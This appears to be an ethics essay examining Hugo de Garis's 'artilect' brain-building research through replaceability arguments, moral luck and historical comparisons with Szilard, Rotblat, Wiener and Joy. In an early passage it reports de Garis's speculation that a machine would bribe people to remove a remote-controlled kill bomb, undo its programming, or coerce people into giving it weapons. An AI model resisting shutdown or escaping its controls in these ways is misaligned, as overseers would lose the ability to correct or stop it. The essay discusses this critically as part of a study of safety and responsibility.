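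People rightly want stronger evidence of safety when more is at stake. Hansson imagines someone who has checked a revolver and is satisfied that it is empty. He may still object when another person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. A Cosmist might say that the risk from artilects was reasonable because they could easily turn out to be harmless, and de Garis himself thought it plausible that they would ignore people and leave the planet. But he had no evidence of safety comparable to checking the revolver. He believed that nobody could estimate the danger, in part because of the method he had chosen.

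That method was evolution, which de Garis thought was the only way to produce an artilect. Engineers who used it couldn't explain the circuits they made. He expected artilects to go on evolving inside their own bodies at electronic speed, until even they didn't understand how they worked. He predicted that the Terrans would use this as an argument against the Cosmists, and he called the argument very strong but offered no answer to it.

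He also rejected every safeguard that his readers proposed:

- One reader wanted to build "respect for humanity" into the artilects' basic software, much as Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have laws that stop them from harming people. De Garis replied that random mutations would change the circuits, and that a clever enough artilect could simply undo the programming.
- Another wanted to put a remote-controlled bomb in each machine. De Garis thought an intelligent machine would see this as a threat and might bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure for cancer. If the intelligence was spread over a network, people might have to destroy something as useful as the internet to switch it off.
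- A third suggested keeping the machines away from weapons. De Garis replied that an artilect could bribe, threaten or persuade people until it got them.
- He even had the Terrans argue against testing artilects in the factory, since one might suddenly become far more intelligent during the test.

These are good objections, and they make de Garis's position worse. He thought the method he was developing made reliable safeguards impossible, and he hoped it would one day produce artilects. An engineer who becomes convinced that no brakes will ever work on a new kind of car has a strong reason to stop building it or to start working on brakes.

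The best defence is that de Garis's own modules were harmless. A network of a thousand neurons that switches on after four pulses can't hurt anybody, even if nobody understands its wiring, and he expected the early artificial brains to be fairly predictable too. This defence applies to the modules themselves, leaving aside whatever small difference they made to the odds of a later catastrophe, but not to his larger aim, because he presented evolution as the way to build machines that nobody would be able to predict. Any very intelligent machine may be hard to understand, as a Cosmist could point out, but some are easier to check than others, and de Garis never gave that as a reason to prefer one method to another.

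### Safety research as a third option

De Garis usually described the decision as a choice between building artilects and not building them. But a brain builder in the 1990s could also have researched how to make such machines safer.

In a famous precedent, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where the scientists agreed on guidelines and the work went ahead.

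De Garis's project was well suited to this kind of work. His modules were small and his machine could evolve a new one in seconds, so he could have evolved hundreds for the same task and compared how they behaved in new situations. He could also have lowered the scores of modules that behaved unpredictably, since a genetic algorithm can select for anything the engineer can measure. He admitted that it might be possible to work out step by step how a single module functioned, but thought this would be of little use because it wouldn't help anyone design other modules. He didn't consider whether it would help to make modules safe.

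De Garis had some excuses. Hardly anyone was doing technical research on AI safety at the time, and ATR was paying him to build a brain. He also called for research into the ethics and politics of artilects. A Cosmist could argue that safety work might backfire, because a safeguard that seems to work could encourage people to build something they would otherwise have feared. And de Garis sincerely believed that no safeguard could eliminate the risk.

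But a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to be valuable. In a world of 10 billion people, cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% saves 100 million lives on average. Even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 10 billion deaths saves 10,000 lives on average. A Cosmist who thinks a chance of 10^-26 is enough to justify risking everybody's life should have agreed that this easily justified a few years of a small laboratory's time.

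## Does it matter that others would build the machines, or that they were decades away?

De Garis had two more reasons for carrying on, and neither depended on what an artilect was worth. He thought that other people would build the machines if he didn't, and that the danger was still decades away. Many scientists have defended risky research in these ways, and both defences have some truth, but de Garis undercut them with other claims he made about himself and the future.

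### "Others will succeed"

De Garis expected business and the armed forces to push artificial brains forward whatever any one researcher did. In the 2001 text of *The Artilect War*, he imagined industrialists who had devoted their lives to the new products and would make them "warm and fuzzy" to calm the public. If people objected to the military research too, governments would make it more secret; governments would also try Terran saboteurs for treason and give their jobs to Cosmists.

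De Garis believed that research in his field would stop only if a public outcry was strong enough to produce a police state. He wrote of his own project, "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed."

De Garis never put these remarks together into a full defence, but the argument would be roughly that the machines will come with or without him, so his work makes no difference to whether billions of people die, and he therefore does nothing wrong by doing it. Those conclusions don't follow even if the machines are certain to come, because he might still affect when and how they arrive.

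The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which the journal *Etyka* published in Polish translation (Glover, 2003). He begins with a scientist who agrees to develop chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would be better off without such a programme, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he refuses. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse even a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to take the job. Yet he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute.

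People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone behaved like that. When de Garis argued from his Terran side, he did this by imagining all the brain builders stopping at once. Glover doubted that this helps. The scientist proposes to take a weapons job only when an equally good biologist would otherwise take it. If everyone did that, the same weapons would exist, whereas the result would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons. De Garis could decide only for himself, so he couldn't make all the brain builders stop.

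Glover thought side effects offered a more promising answer to the scientist. The scientist could do something useful instead. By refusing on principle, he might slightly improve the moral climate of his profession, and he could campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are small for an unknown scientist with a large family and no prospect of another job, and Glover accepted that such a person might be right to take the work. They are much larger for someone as prominent as the philosopher Bertrand Russell. De Garis was less prominent than Russell, but he was in *Guinness World Records* and spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. If the best-known brain builder in the world had resigned because he thought his work might lead to billions of deaths, other researchers would have heard about it.

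Side effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. A small party that wins a few more votes looks more worth voting for, so it wins more votes next time. New research fields grow in a similar way. De Garis hoped to prove within a year or so that brain building was possible, and he expected this to create a new research field by 2005. He was trying to start a spiral, and if he had succeeded, he would have attracted many of the "others" who would have built the machines without him.

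### George and his rival

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, invented the most famous case of this kind. His *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and an overworked wife. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

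If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted this. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and he connected this with integrity. On this view, George can refuse to make weapons without being responsible for everything his rival makes.

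Judged by consequences, George has a better excuse than de Garis, because George would slow the work down. De Garis was much more like George's rival. He worked as hard as he could to speed the work up, and wanted a new machine every four or five years, with the next one about a thousand times more powerful than the last. It is also hard to see who would have replaced him. Other researchers were working with far smaller networks, so if ATR had hired one of them instead, it would probably have got a more modest project.

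De Garis could, however, use Williams's idea of integrity in his own defence. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), explain that Williams saw people as having "projects and commitments", such as caring for one's own child, that they can't just trade for whatever would do the most good overall. De Garis called brain building his dream and his religion, so he would have betrayed a commitment by giving it up, as George would by taking the weapons job. Perhaps nobody should expect him to abandon it for a tiny change in the odds of a distant war.

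This does explain why stopping would have been a great loss to him. But George's commitment is to keep out of something dangerous, which doesn't require anyone else to bear a risk, while de Garis's required billions of other people to bear one. And if each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, de Garis can't pass his share of the responsibility to the people who would have done the work in his place.

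The blog post *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* objects that Williams gives George artificially few choices, since a chemist in poor health could test water or soil for a living. The objection applies even more strongly to de Garis, who could have gone back to the computer industry, where he had earned a living but been bored.

### Would leaving have changed anything?

More recent writers have applied the same reasoning to choosing a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the Scottish philosopher MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should give weight to how much difference a person makes, and that this is often the most important consideration in choosing a career. He used the argument to defend taking a well-paid but morally doubtful job in order to give the money away. If someone else would otherwise have done the job, most of the harm would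 have happened anyway, but the donations wouldn't have.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that comparing a worker only with his replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves another job empty, somebody else fills that one, and so on down a chain. If de Garis had turned down ATR and the laboratory had hired a brain builder from elsewhere, ATR would have lost nothing. But the field might still have ended up one brain builder short, unless someone from outside the field had filled the last job in the chain.

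80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later regretted how it had used the idea. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says that the organisation had told readers their direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and had offered this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Readers then overstated the argument, and 80,000 Hours concluded that it might have been better not to draw attention to it. Glover had already worried that people who accepted such excuses would use bad versions of them to rationalise terrible behaviour, according to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021).

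Even a good version of the argument that others would build the machines doesn't give anyone a reason to do the work. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Five people are available to rescue them, and any four can lift them out by standing on a platform. One of the five could instead save ten other people alone. If she joins the rescue, she might credit herself with a quarter of it, or 25 lives. But the other four can save the miners without her, so she should go and save the ten.

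If de Garis was as replaceable as the first defence requires, others would have taken his place, and he could have left to do something that nobody else was doing, such as the safety research that his small modules suited so well. His work would also have done nothing for the Cosmist dream, since the artilects would have arrived on the same day without him. He can't justify the work by saying it brought artilects closer and also defend it as safe because it changed nothing.

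### Four billion deaths

De Garis could fall back on the weaker claim that his work made too small a difference to matter. Glover tests this with a story about a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 beans each. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody notices one missing bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

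Progress in research is a little like this, because thousands of small results add up. The outbreak of a war is more like an election, in which a single vote may decide the result but most make no difference. Nobody knows in advance which contribution will be decisive, so contributors have to consider the chance that theirs will be. Parfit argued in the same book that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high.

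Suppose an artilect war would kill 4 billion people, which is well within the range de Garis predicted. If his work raised the chance of that war by one in a billion, it would cause 4 more deaths in expectation. If it raised the chance by one in a million, it would cause 4,000.

His work could also do harm without making the war any more likely. Suppose the war is bound to happen, but his work brings it forward by a day. Each of the 4 billion victims loses a day of life. That adds up to almost 11 million years, or about 137,000 lives of 80 years each.

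| Effect of the work | Expected cost if the war kills 4 billion |
|---|---|
| Raises the chance of war by one in a billion | 4 lives |
| Raises the chance of war by one in a million | 4,000 lives |
| Brings a certain war forward by one minute | About 7,600 years of life, or 95 lifetimes |
| Brings a certain war forward by one day | About 11 million years of life, or 137,000 lifetimes |

All of these effects are guesses, and nobody could have measured them. Averages are as rough a guide here as they were to the worth of an artilect, although the number of people alive limits how many deaths can go into this sum. De Garis might have made the war less likely, for example if the money he spent on evolved modules would otherwise have gone to a method that worked better. If his work brought the war forward, it probably brought the useful robots forward too. By his own account, they would spare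 people a great deal of boring, dirty and dangerous labour, and they might save more lives than a one-in-a-billion chance of war would take on average.

So the figures don't prove that de Garis should have stopped. But a person who expects billions of deaths can't dismiss his own contribution just because it is small. He needs a reason to think it is zero or that the benefits of his work outweigh it, and de Garis never tried to work out whether they did.

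### The father of evolvable hardware

De Garis did not usually describe himself as easy to replace. In the 2001 text he called himself "the father of evolvable hardware" and of evolutionary engineering, which he described as the technologies that made brain building possible. In his February 2001 essay, he introduced himself as "the planet's pioneering brain builder". He expected other brain builders to start work "in the next few years", which implies there were hardly any yet.

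A pioneer can be replaceable in the long run and still make something happen sooner. If Columbus had stayed at home, another European would have reached the Americas before long. De Garis's best-known idea was probably similar, because a Japanese group led by Tetsuya Higuchi was also working on evolving circuits in reprogrammable chips in the early 1990s. But if de Garis was right about his own importance, he brought brain building forward by some months or years, and the table gives an idea of how much that could matter. If he was wrong, his work was less dangerous, but he also deserved much less credit than he claimed.

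People can be tempted to claim all the credit and only part of the blame. According to a criticism of MacAskill on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre for practical ethics, people who take harmful jobs and give money away can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because they share it with many colleagues. De Garis did feel blame, but he said that others would succeed where he failed, and he didn't say that they would deserve the title of father just as much.

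The pressure to build the machines, which supposedly made de Garis replaceable, came partly from decisions by people like him. In the 2008 paper, he wrote that building artilects would be inevitable "because we will choose to do it". An event that depends on people's choices may be very likely, but each person who chooses it helps to make it likely.

The history of poison gas shows how this can happen. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, describes how the German chemist Fritz Haber supervised the release of about 168 tons of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915. The British made their own chlorine attack that September. Haber knew that his programme had started an arms race that every side had to join to avoid losing the war, and Schummer treats his appeal to that race as a way of playing down a scientist's responsibility. The race might have begun without Haber, since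 the French had used tear gas grenades in August 1914, but he still did much to create the pressure he described.

De Garis made no weapons and killed nobody, so his actions aren't comparable with Haber's. But he tried to add to a pressure that he called unstoppable. In 2001 he dreamed of national brain-building projects in Japan, America, Europe and China, with budgets of billions of dollars, and he later lobbied for one in China.

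### Too early to stop

De Garis's other defence was about timing: he wrote in 2001 that it would be "premature" to stop research on artificial brains. He expected human-level intelligence to take decades and thought robots would mostly be a benefit for the next 30 or 40 years. He thought humanity could decide whether to go further once the machines became really smart and threatened to become much smarter. In the essay he said that the machines would be "far too useful to be suppressed" for about 30 years.

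That phrase can mean that people shouldn't suppress the machines or that they won't be able to. De Garis believed both. His other predictions in the 2001 book text show why this is a problem.

| Expected date | What de Garis expected |
|---|---|
| By 2005 | Brain building is an established research field |
| About 2011 | Millions of people own household robots, and the United States and China spend billions of dollars a year on brain-building research |
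| About 2021 | The brain-building industry is worth about a trillion dollars a year |
| 2030s | Robots do much of the boring, dirty and dangerous work |
| After 2050 | Machines reach human intelligence |

On this timetable, about 30 years would pass between the industry's first trillion-dollar year and the arrival of human-level machines. By then millions of people would depend on the industry for their living, and he thought the economic momentum alone would make it almost impossible to stop. So he was proposing to postpone the decision until after people had, by his own account, lost most of their power to make it.

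De Garis thought the fear of extermination was one of the strongest human emotions and might be strong enough to counter the industry. But he also thought a clash between the two had "all the hallmarks" of a terrible war. If he was right, there was a strong argument for deciding early, because the world could stop brain building fairly peacefully while it was limited to a few laboratories and a robot kitten, but would very probably have to fight over it later.

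He also understood that machines could go from far below human level to matching it quickly. To teach readers about exponential growth, he printed a list of numbers that starts at 0.1 and keeps doubling. The numbers stay low for a long time and then shoot up. If the ability of machines doubles every year, they are at about a thousandth of the human level ten years before they match humans, and at about 3% five years before. If the public needed five to ten years to react, as he thought, it would have to start while the machines were still far stupider than people, when most voters would see nothing to worry about. He concluded that brain builders should warn the public early, but not that they should slow down.

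De Garis never said how smart a machine would have to be before he would stop. He planned to work into his seventies, through about four more generations of machine, and he didn't expect true artilects in his lifetime, so by his own timetable it would have been too early to stop at any point in his career. The next generation of researchers could have said the same for most of their careers, which would have left the decision to the people with the most to lose by stopping.

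### The Collingridge dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have planned for traffic jams and smog, and when people later recognized these problems, they had already built their cities around the car.

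Unlike most inventors, de Garis claimed to know in advance the harm his work would lead to. Inventors who do not know what will happen can reasonably wait to find out. If he really knew that a terrible war was coming, he had less reason to wait than they did.

But he didn't know it, and his forecast was weak. Governments would have been foolish to ban research because one enthusiast had drawn a graph of war deaths. Early research is often harmless, as his own modules were. If society banned every field that might lead to something dangerous in 50 years, it would have to ban much of physics, chemistry and biology, and would lose the medicines they produce as well as the weapons.

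A ban in 2001 would also probably have stopped the wrong research. A government that trusted de Garis would have banned work on evolved networks, but might have allowed the method that led to the AI systems of 2026. This is a good reason to wait for evidence before passing laws against a technology.

The lack of proof would have restrained a government, but it was a weaker reason for de Garis to carry on, because he believed his forecast. A government needs strong evidence before it forces thousands of people to stop their work, but a person needs much less to stop his own. A cook who thinks the fish has probably gone off should not serve it, even though a health inspector would need a laboratory test before closing the restaurant.

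He could also have chosen a course between stopping and pressing ahead. Because nobody can reliably foresee a technology's effects, Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. De Garis could have kept his project small, refused to promote national programmes, and named in advance a level of ability at which he would stop. These steps would have let him study his modules for years, and they would have been consistent with his claim that humanity should make the final decision. Instead, he wanted an industry and a NASA-like agency.

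### Moral luck

As far as anyone can tell, the CAM-Brain Machine didn't hasten anything dangerous, because later AI developers used so little of its method. De Garis may have drawn some talented people into the field by talking about godlike machines, but that would be very hard to trace. Most people will feel that he deserves less blame than if his work had led to a catastrophe, although he couldn't have known that others would make so little use of his method.

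Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous with a pair of papers in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. He has committed a fairly minor offence if nobody is there, but people will blame him far more if he kills a pedestrian, even though he did the same thing and had no control over where the pedestrian was. Nagel thought that we can't easily give up either the belief that people are to blame only for what they control or the habit of blaming them for how things turn out.

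De Garis was lucky in this way, and possibly luckier than the driver, who did endanger people. De Garis may have been more like a man who drives drunk down a street that, unknown to him, the police have closed to pedestrians. This man puts almost nobody at risk, but he was willing to endanger people, and his friends would be right to think worse of him for that.

De Garis's project failed and nobody died, so he isn't to blame for any deaths and nobody has a claim against him for harm. But the failure doesn't change what he was willing to risk. A second researcher in 1993 might have had the same fears and hopes but chosen the method that developers later used to build powerful AI. If that researcher was reckless to begin, so was de Garis, since neither could have known which method would succeed.

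Williams made a different point with a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin's life, in which Gauguin abandons his family and goes to Tahiti because he believes he can become a great painter there. Williams suggested that only success could justify the choice, and that Gauguin couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed. If an accident had stopped him from painting, he would never have known whether he was right, but if he had painted badly, he would have been wrong to go. Even his success didn't give his family any reason to forgive him.

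De Garis also gambled on a great work. His modules had been evolving badly before Starlab went bankrupt, so his failure was more like bad painting than like Gauguin's accident. He therefore can't point to a finished brain and say that it was worth the risk. A finished brain might have persuaded other Cosmists, but it would have given the people he put at risk no more reason to accept the gamble than the paintings gave Gauguin's family.

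## Does warning the public discharge a builder's responsibility?

De Garis thought that building artificial brains gave him a duty to warn people about them. He told Goertzel in the profile *Hugo de Garis* that he felt "a strong moral obligation" to get people talking about the field because he was helping to pioneer it. In the 2001 book text, he added that brain builders would be the first to know how intelligent the machines were becoming, "since obviously it is we who are making these things happen". He also hoped people would take the alarm more seriously because a professional brain builder was raising it.

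De Garis never claimed that his warnings made up for his work. But he did very little about the danger apart from warning people and asking others to study the problem, so how we judge his conduct depends heavily on whether that was enough.

### The campaign

De Garis first addressed other scholars. *AI Magazine* put his 1989 article on its cover. In the philosophy paper he wrote that year, he called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy to study artilects. By 2001 he was, in his words, "constantly on the world media", in countries including the United States, Britain, France, Australia and Poland. Every four years he went to the World Economic Forum in Davos "to entertain the billionaires".

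De Garis had planned how to spread his warning. Journalists would learn about the problem from a book, then write about it for the reading public. Television and radio would reach everyone else, since he thought only about half the population read books. He and his partners already had a title, *Artilect*, for a Hollywood film.

In the spring of 2000, the Discovery Channel spent three weeks filming de Garis for a ten-minute documentary, which he expected several hundred million people to see. The locations included a First World War cemetery at Ypres and a bleak part of Spain. Bryan Moss came across the film at two in the morning and described it in a mailing-list post titled *Hugo de Garis*. He wrote that it showed a nuclear bomb, human skulls, and de Garis looking serious next to his machine. De Garis told viewers that people often asked whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and answered,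 "Yes, I think I am." Moss thought the film was sensationalist.

De Garis had less success with the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer, whom he considered the most eminent applied ethicist in the world. He spent about a year trying to persuade Singer to write a book called "Artilect Ethics". Singer replied that he wasn't sure where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed this in his book as an example of how hard it was to get people to believe him, and added that Singer had a very open mind. An American literary agent had already told him that an early draft was "quite well written" but "fantastical". His laboratory and doctorate evidently didn't make him credible to everybody, and his talk of machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people probably made him less so.

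De Garis also asked very little of the people he warned. In 1989 he wanted a world conference and the beginnings of a world government, which only governments could provide. By 2001 he mainly wanted people to debate the issue early. In his February essay, he wrote that humanity should have the chance to "nip the rise of the 21st century artilect in the bud". In the book he invited readers to contact him if they could think of a plausible future without a catastrophe, because it might help him sleep. He didn't campaign for a legal limit on the intelligence of machines, inspections of laboratories or money for safety research. The Discovery film would have frightened viewers who believed it, but it gave them nothing to do about the danger.

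### Three duties

Suppose an engineer learns that her factory is leaking poison into a river. She should warn the villagers downstream so that they can stop drinking the water, close any valve she controls, and help get the leak repaired if she can. The warning fulfils her duty to inform people, but not her duties to avoid contributing to the harm and to help prevent it.

De Garis worked hard to warn people about the war he predicted, but he did nothing to avoid contributing to it. He continued his research and sought money to expand it. His warnings could help prevent a war only if they led someone to do something useful, and he left others to work out what that might be.

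A warning can reduce the responsibility of the person who gives it if the people warned can avoid the danger. If a mountain guide explains the dangers of a climb and the client goes anyway, the guide is less responsible for a fall, because the client could have stayed at home. The people who heard de Garis could not avoid an artilect war by individual choice. They could protect themselves only by acting together against an industry he was trying to start. He also expected the war late in the twenty-first century, so most of the people it would kill had not been born when he gave his warnings.

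De Garis could answer that in a democracy a scientist should give people the facts and let them decide. If researchers stopped work because of their own fears, a few nervous experts would be deciding for everyone. This is a reasonable argument against a scientist who tries to stop other people's research, but a much weaker one against a scientist who gives up his own, because the public could still pay somebody else to do it. The public also didn't need de Garis to keep building while it decided.

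### Szilard: warning from the inside

De Garis wrote that brain builders ought to foresee the political consequences of their work, and he had in mind people with the "combined technical and political talents of a Szilard". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, in 1933. He gave several warnings over the next twelve years, changing what he asked for as the facts changed.

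In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Szilard and his Italian colleague Enrico Fermi both wanted to be cautious. For Fermi, that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and take precautions. So Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, and proposed that their colleagues stop publishing. As Weart describes it in *Scientists with a secret*, the physicists had to choose between their tradition of open inquiry and keeping a deadly secret.

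Szilard's group nearly succeeded in getting physicists to withhold their results. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American report on the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to the plan, but Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had received one letter on the subject before all the Americans had joined. Most publication then continued freely for about another year.

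Szilard also feared that Germany would build a bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger, and he then worked on the American bomb. By the spring of 1945 Germany was no longer a threat, and he tried to prevent the bomb's use. According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman.

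On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 co-signers, in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard had sent an earlier version to colleagues at other laboratories with a cover letter dated 4 July, which pointed out that people widely condemned Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and that scientists on the bomb project would have far less excuse for keeping quiet. But according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the secretary of war saw it before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

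Szilard and his colleagues had more success after the war. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge.

Szilard's example partly supports de Garis. Szilard helped to make the bomb and also warned about it, and few people would say that he should have kept quiet because of his part in making it. But he took his warnings to people who could act on them and told them exactly what he wanted. He also had a better reason for building, since he thought that Germany might get the bomb first, while de Garis, by his own account a pioneer, had no such rival.

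### Rotblat: leaving without a warning

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat also joined the bomb project because of Germany. The Independent quoted him recalling that when he first saw in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, he tried to put it out of his mind. He was afraid that somebody else would build it, and it did not occur to him that he might build it himself.

At a dinner in Los Alamos in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Later that year it became clear that the Germans had given up on their own bomb. Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that he then had no reason to stay, so he asked to leave. The chief of intelligence produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, but he still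 had to agree not to tell anybody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which his former colleagues tested less than seven months later. It didn't warn anybody either, because he couldn't explain why he had left. In 1944 he had stopped contributing but could not yet inform people, roughly the opposite of de Garis's position.

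After the war, Rotblat moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work. He also organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy to the British public. Through this work he came to know Bertrand Russell, and their collaboration led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. How much safer the conferences made the world is hard to measure, but they gave governments a channel for discussing arms control when official relations were bad.

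Rotblat had asked colleagues who shared his worries why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and that the time to debate the bomb's use would come after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The first two groups were not ready to have the debate until the bomb already existed. They were making much the same argument as de Garis did when he called it premature to stop.

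Rotblat didn't claim to be a better person than others. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. But his reason for taking part could stop applying, and he noticed when it did. De Garis's reason was a religious dream, which no outside event could change.

### Wiener and Joy: what else a warner can do

The closest parallel to de Garis is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener worried about what automatic machines would do to people, but he was not against all military work. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War.

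After the war, a scientist at a large aircraft company that was working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that sharing scientific information was not always innocent. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government, so his protest was only "pro forma", but refusing let him raise the moral issue in public. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

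In *Pure Science*, an article for an American Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) thought Wiener's refusal to send his paper was honourable but "of limited utility". This is fair if Wiener's purpose was to stop missiles, since engineers went on building them. The refusal was much more effective as a warning. People still read his letter, and he might not have attracted so much attention if he had sent the paper with a note about his misgivings.

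Like de Garis, Wiener believed that nobody could stop the new technology. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that the new developments "belong to the age", and that if responsible researchers suppressed their results, the most irresponsible and corruptible engineers would take over. De Garis used a similar belief to help explain why he carried on, but Wiener declined to do the dangerous work even though he expected others to do it. He thought that he and his colleagues should make sure that a large public understood where the work was going, and should confine their own research to the fields furthest from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology.

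Wiener expected automatic factories to put workers out of their jobs, so he also took his warning to the labour unions. One or two senior officials were sympathetic, but they could do no more than he could, because the unions knew how to handle wage disputes and weren't ready for larger questions. In 1949 he tried again, writing to the head of the car workers' union about the threat to manufacturing jobs (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). His efforts did not slow automation, and he had not expected them to. In 1947 he had called his hope that the good would outweigh the harm "very slight".

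Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems scientist, asked for more than any of them. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 had convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines share a danger that nuclear weapons don't have, because they can copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and a large organisation, whereas an individual with the right knowledge might be able to misuse the new technologies.

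He kept his job, so he is open to a milder version of the criticism of de Garis. But he believed that his work on more reliable software made the world safer, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite.

Joy started a large public argument, but no government took his advice. In 2003 Congress passed a law to expand nanotechnology research, although the law also provided for studies of the technology's effects on society.

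None of these four men quickly stopped the thing he feared, so it would be unfair to blame de Garis because his warnings had little effect. But each of them did something de Garis didn't. Szilard made precise requests, Rotblat left, Wiener withheld his work and moved to safer fields, and Joy named the lines of research he wanted people to give up and a condition for stopping his own. Any of these steps would have demanded more of de Garis than another interview, and would have given his listeners a better reason to think he meant his warnings.

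### Warning as advertising

A warning can also be good publicity for the work. In January 2000 the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* carried an article about de Garis, which Colvin (2000), in *AI*, reposted to a mailing list. The article begins with his fear that his experiments may lead to the extermination of the human race, then reports that his machine will create a device with 75 million silicon neurons within 12 months. Together, these claims make the machine sound extraordinarily powerful and the danger urgent. A reader could hardly have guessed that the group was still testing whether single modules of about a thousand neurons would evolve properly.

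De Garis knew that publicity was useful. He thought the management at ATR put up with him partly because his media appearances were "putting their lab on the world map". Each new generation of his machine would need more money and staff. But there is no evidence that anyone funded him because of his warnings. They may have put some people off, since colleagues laughed at his ideas and Singer wondered whether he was a flake.

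Whatever his motives, an exaggerated warning is a bad way to inform people. Someone who warns the public about a danger should also say how far away it is and how much is still guesswork. De Garis did this better in his book, where he admitted his technical troubles, than newspapers and television did in the short reports most people saw.

De Garis understood the risk of crying wolf, and predicted that people would learn to ignore the brain builders if they saw no real intelligence in the machines. People may already have been learning to ignore them. In February 1998 CNN ran a report from Davos under the headline "Swiss scientists warn of robot Armageddon", which one of de Garis's readers later mentioned when writing to him. The robot in the report could learn within a few minutes not to bump into a barrier. Molloy (2001), in *ROBOT*, added "Six more years to go, folks" when passing the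 report on to a mailing list more than three years later.

### Could the warnings bring the war closer?

De Garis conceded that warning the public might bring on the war sooner, but he argued that humanity was more likely to survive a war among humans than an attempt by artilects to exterminate it.

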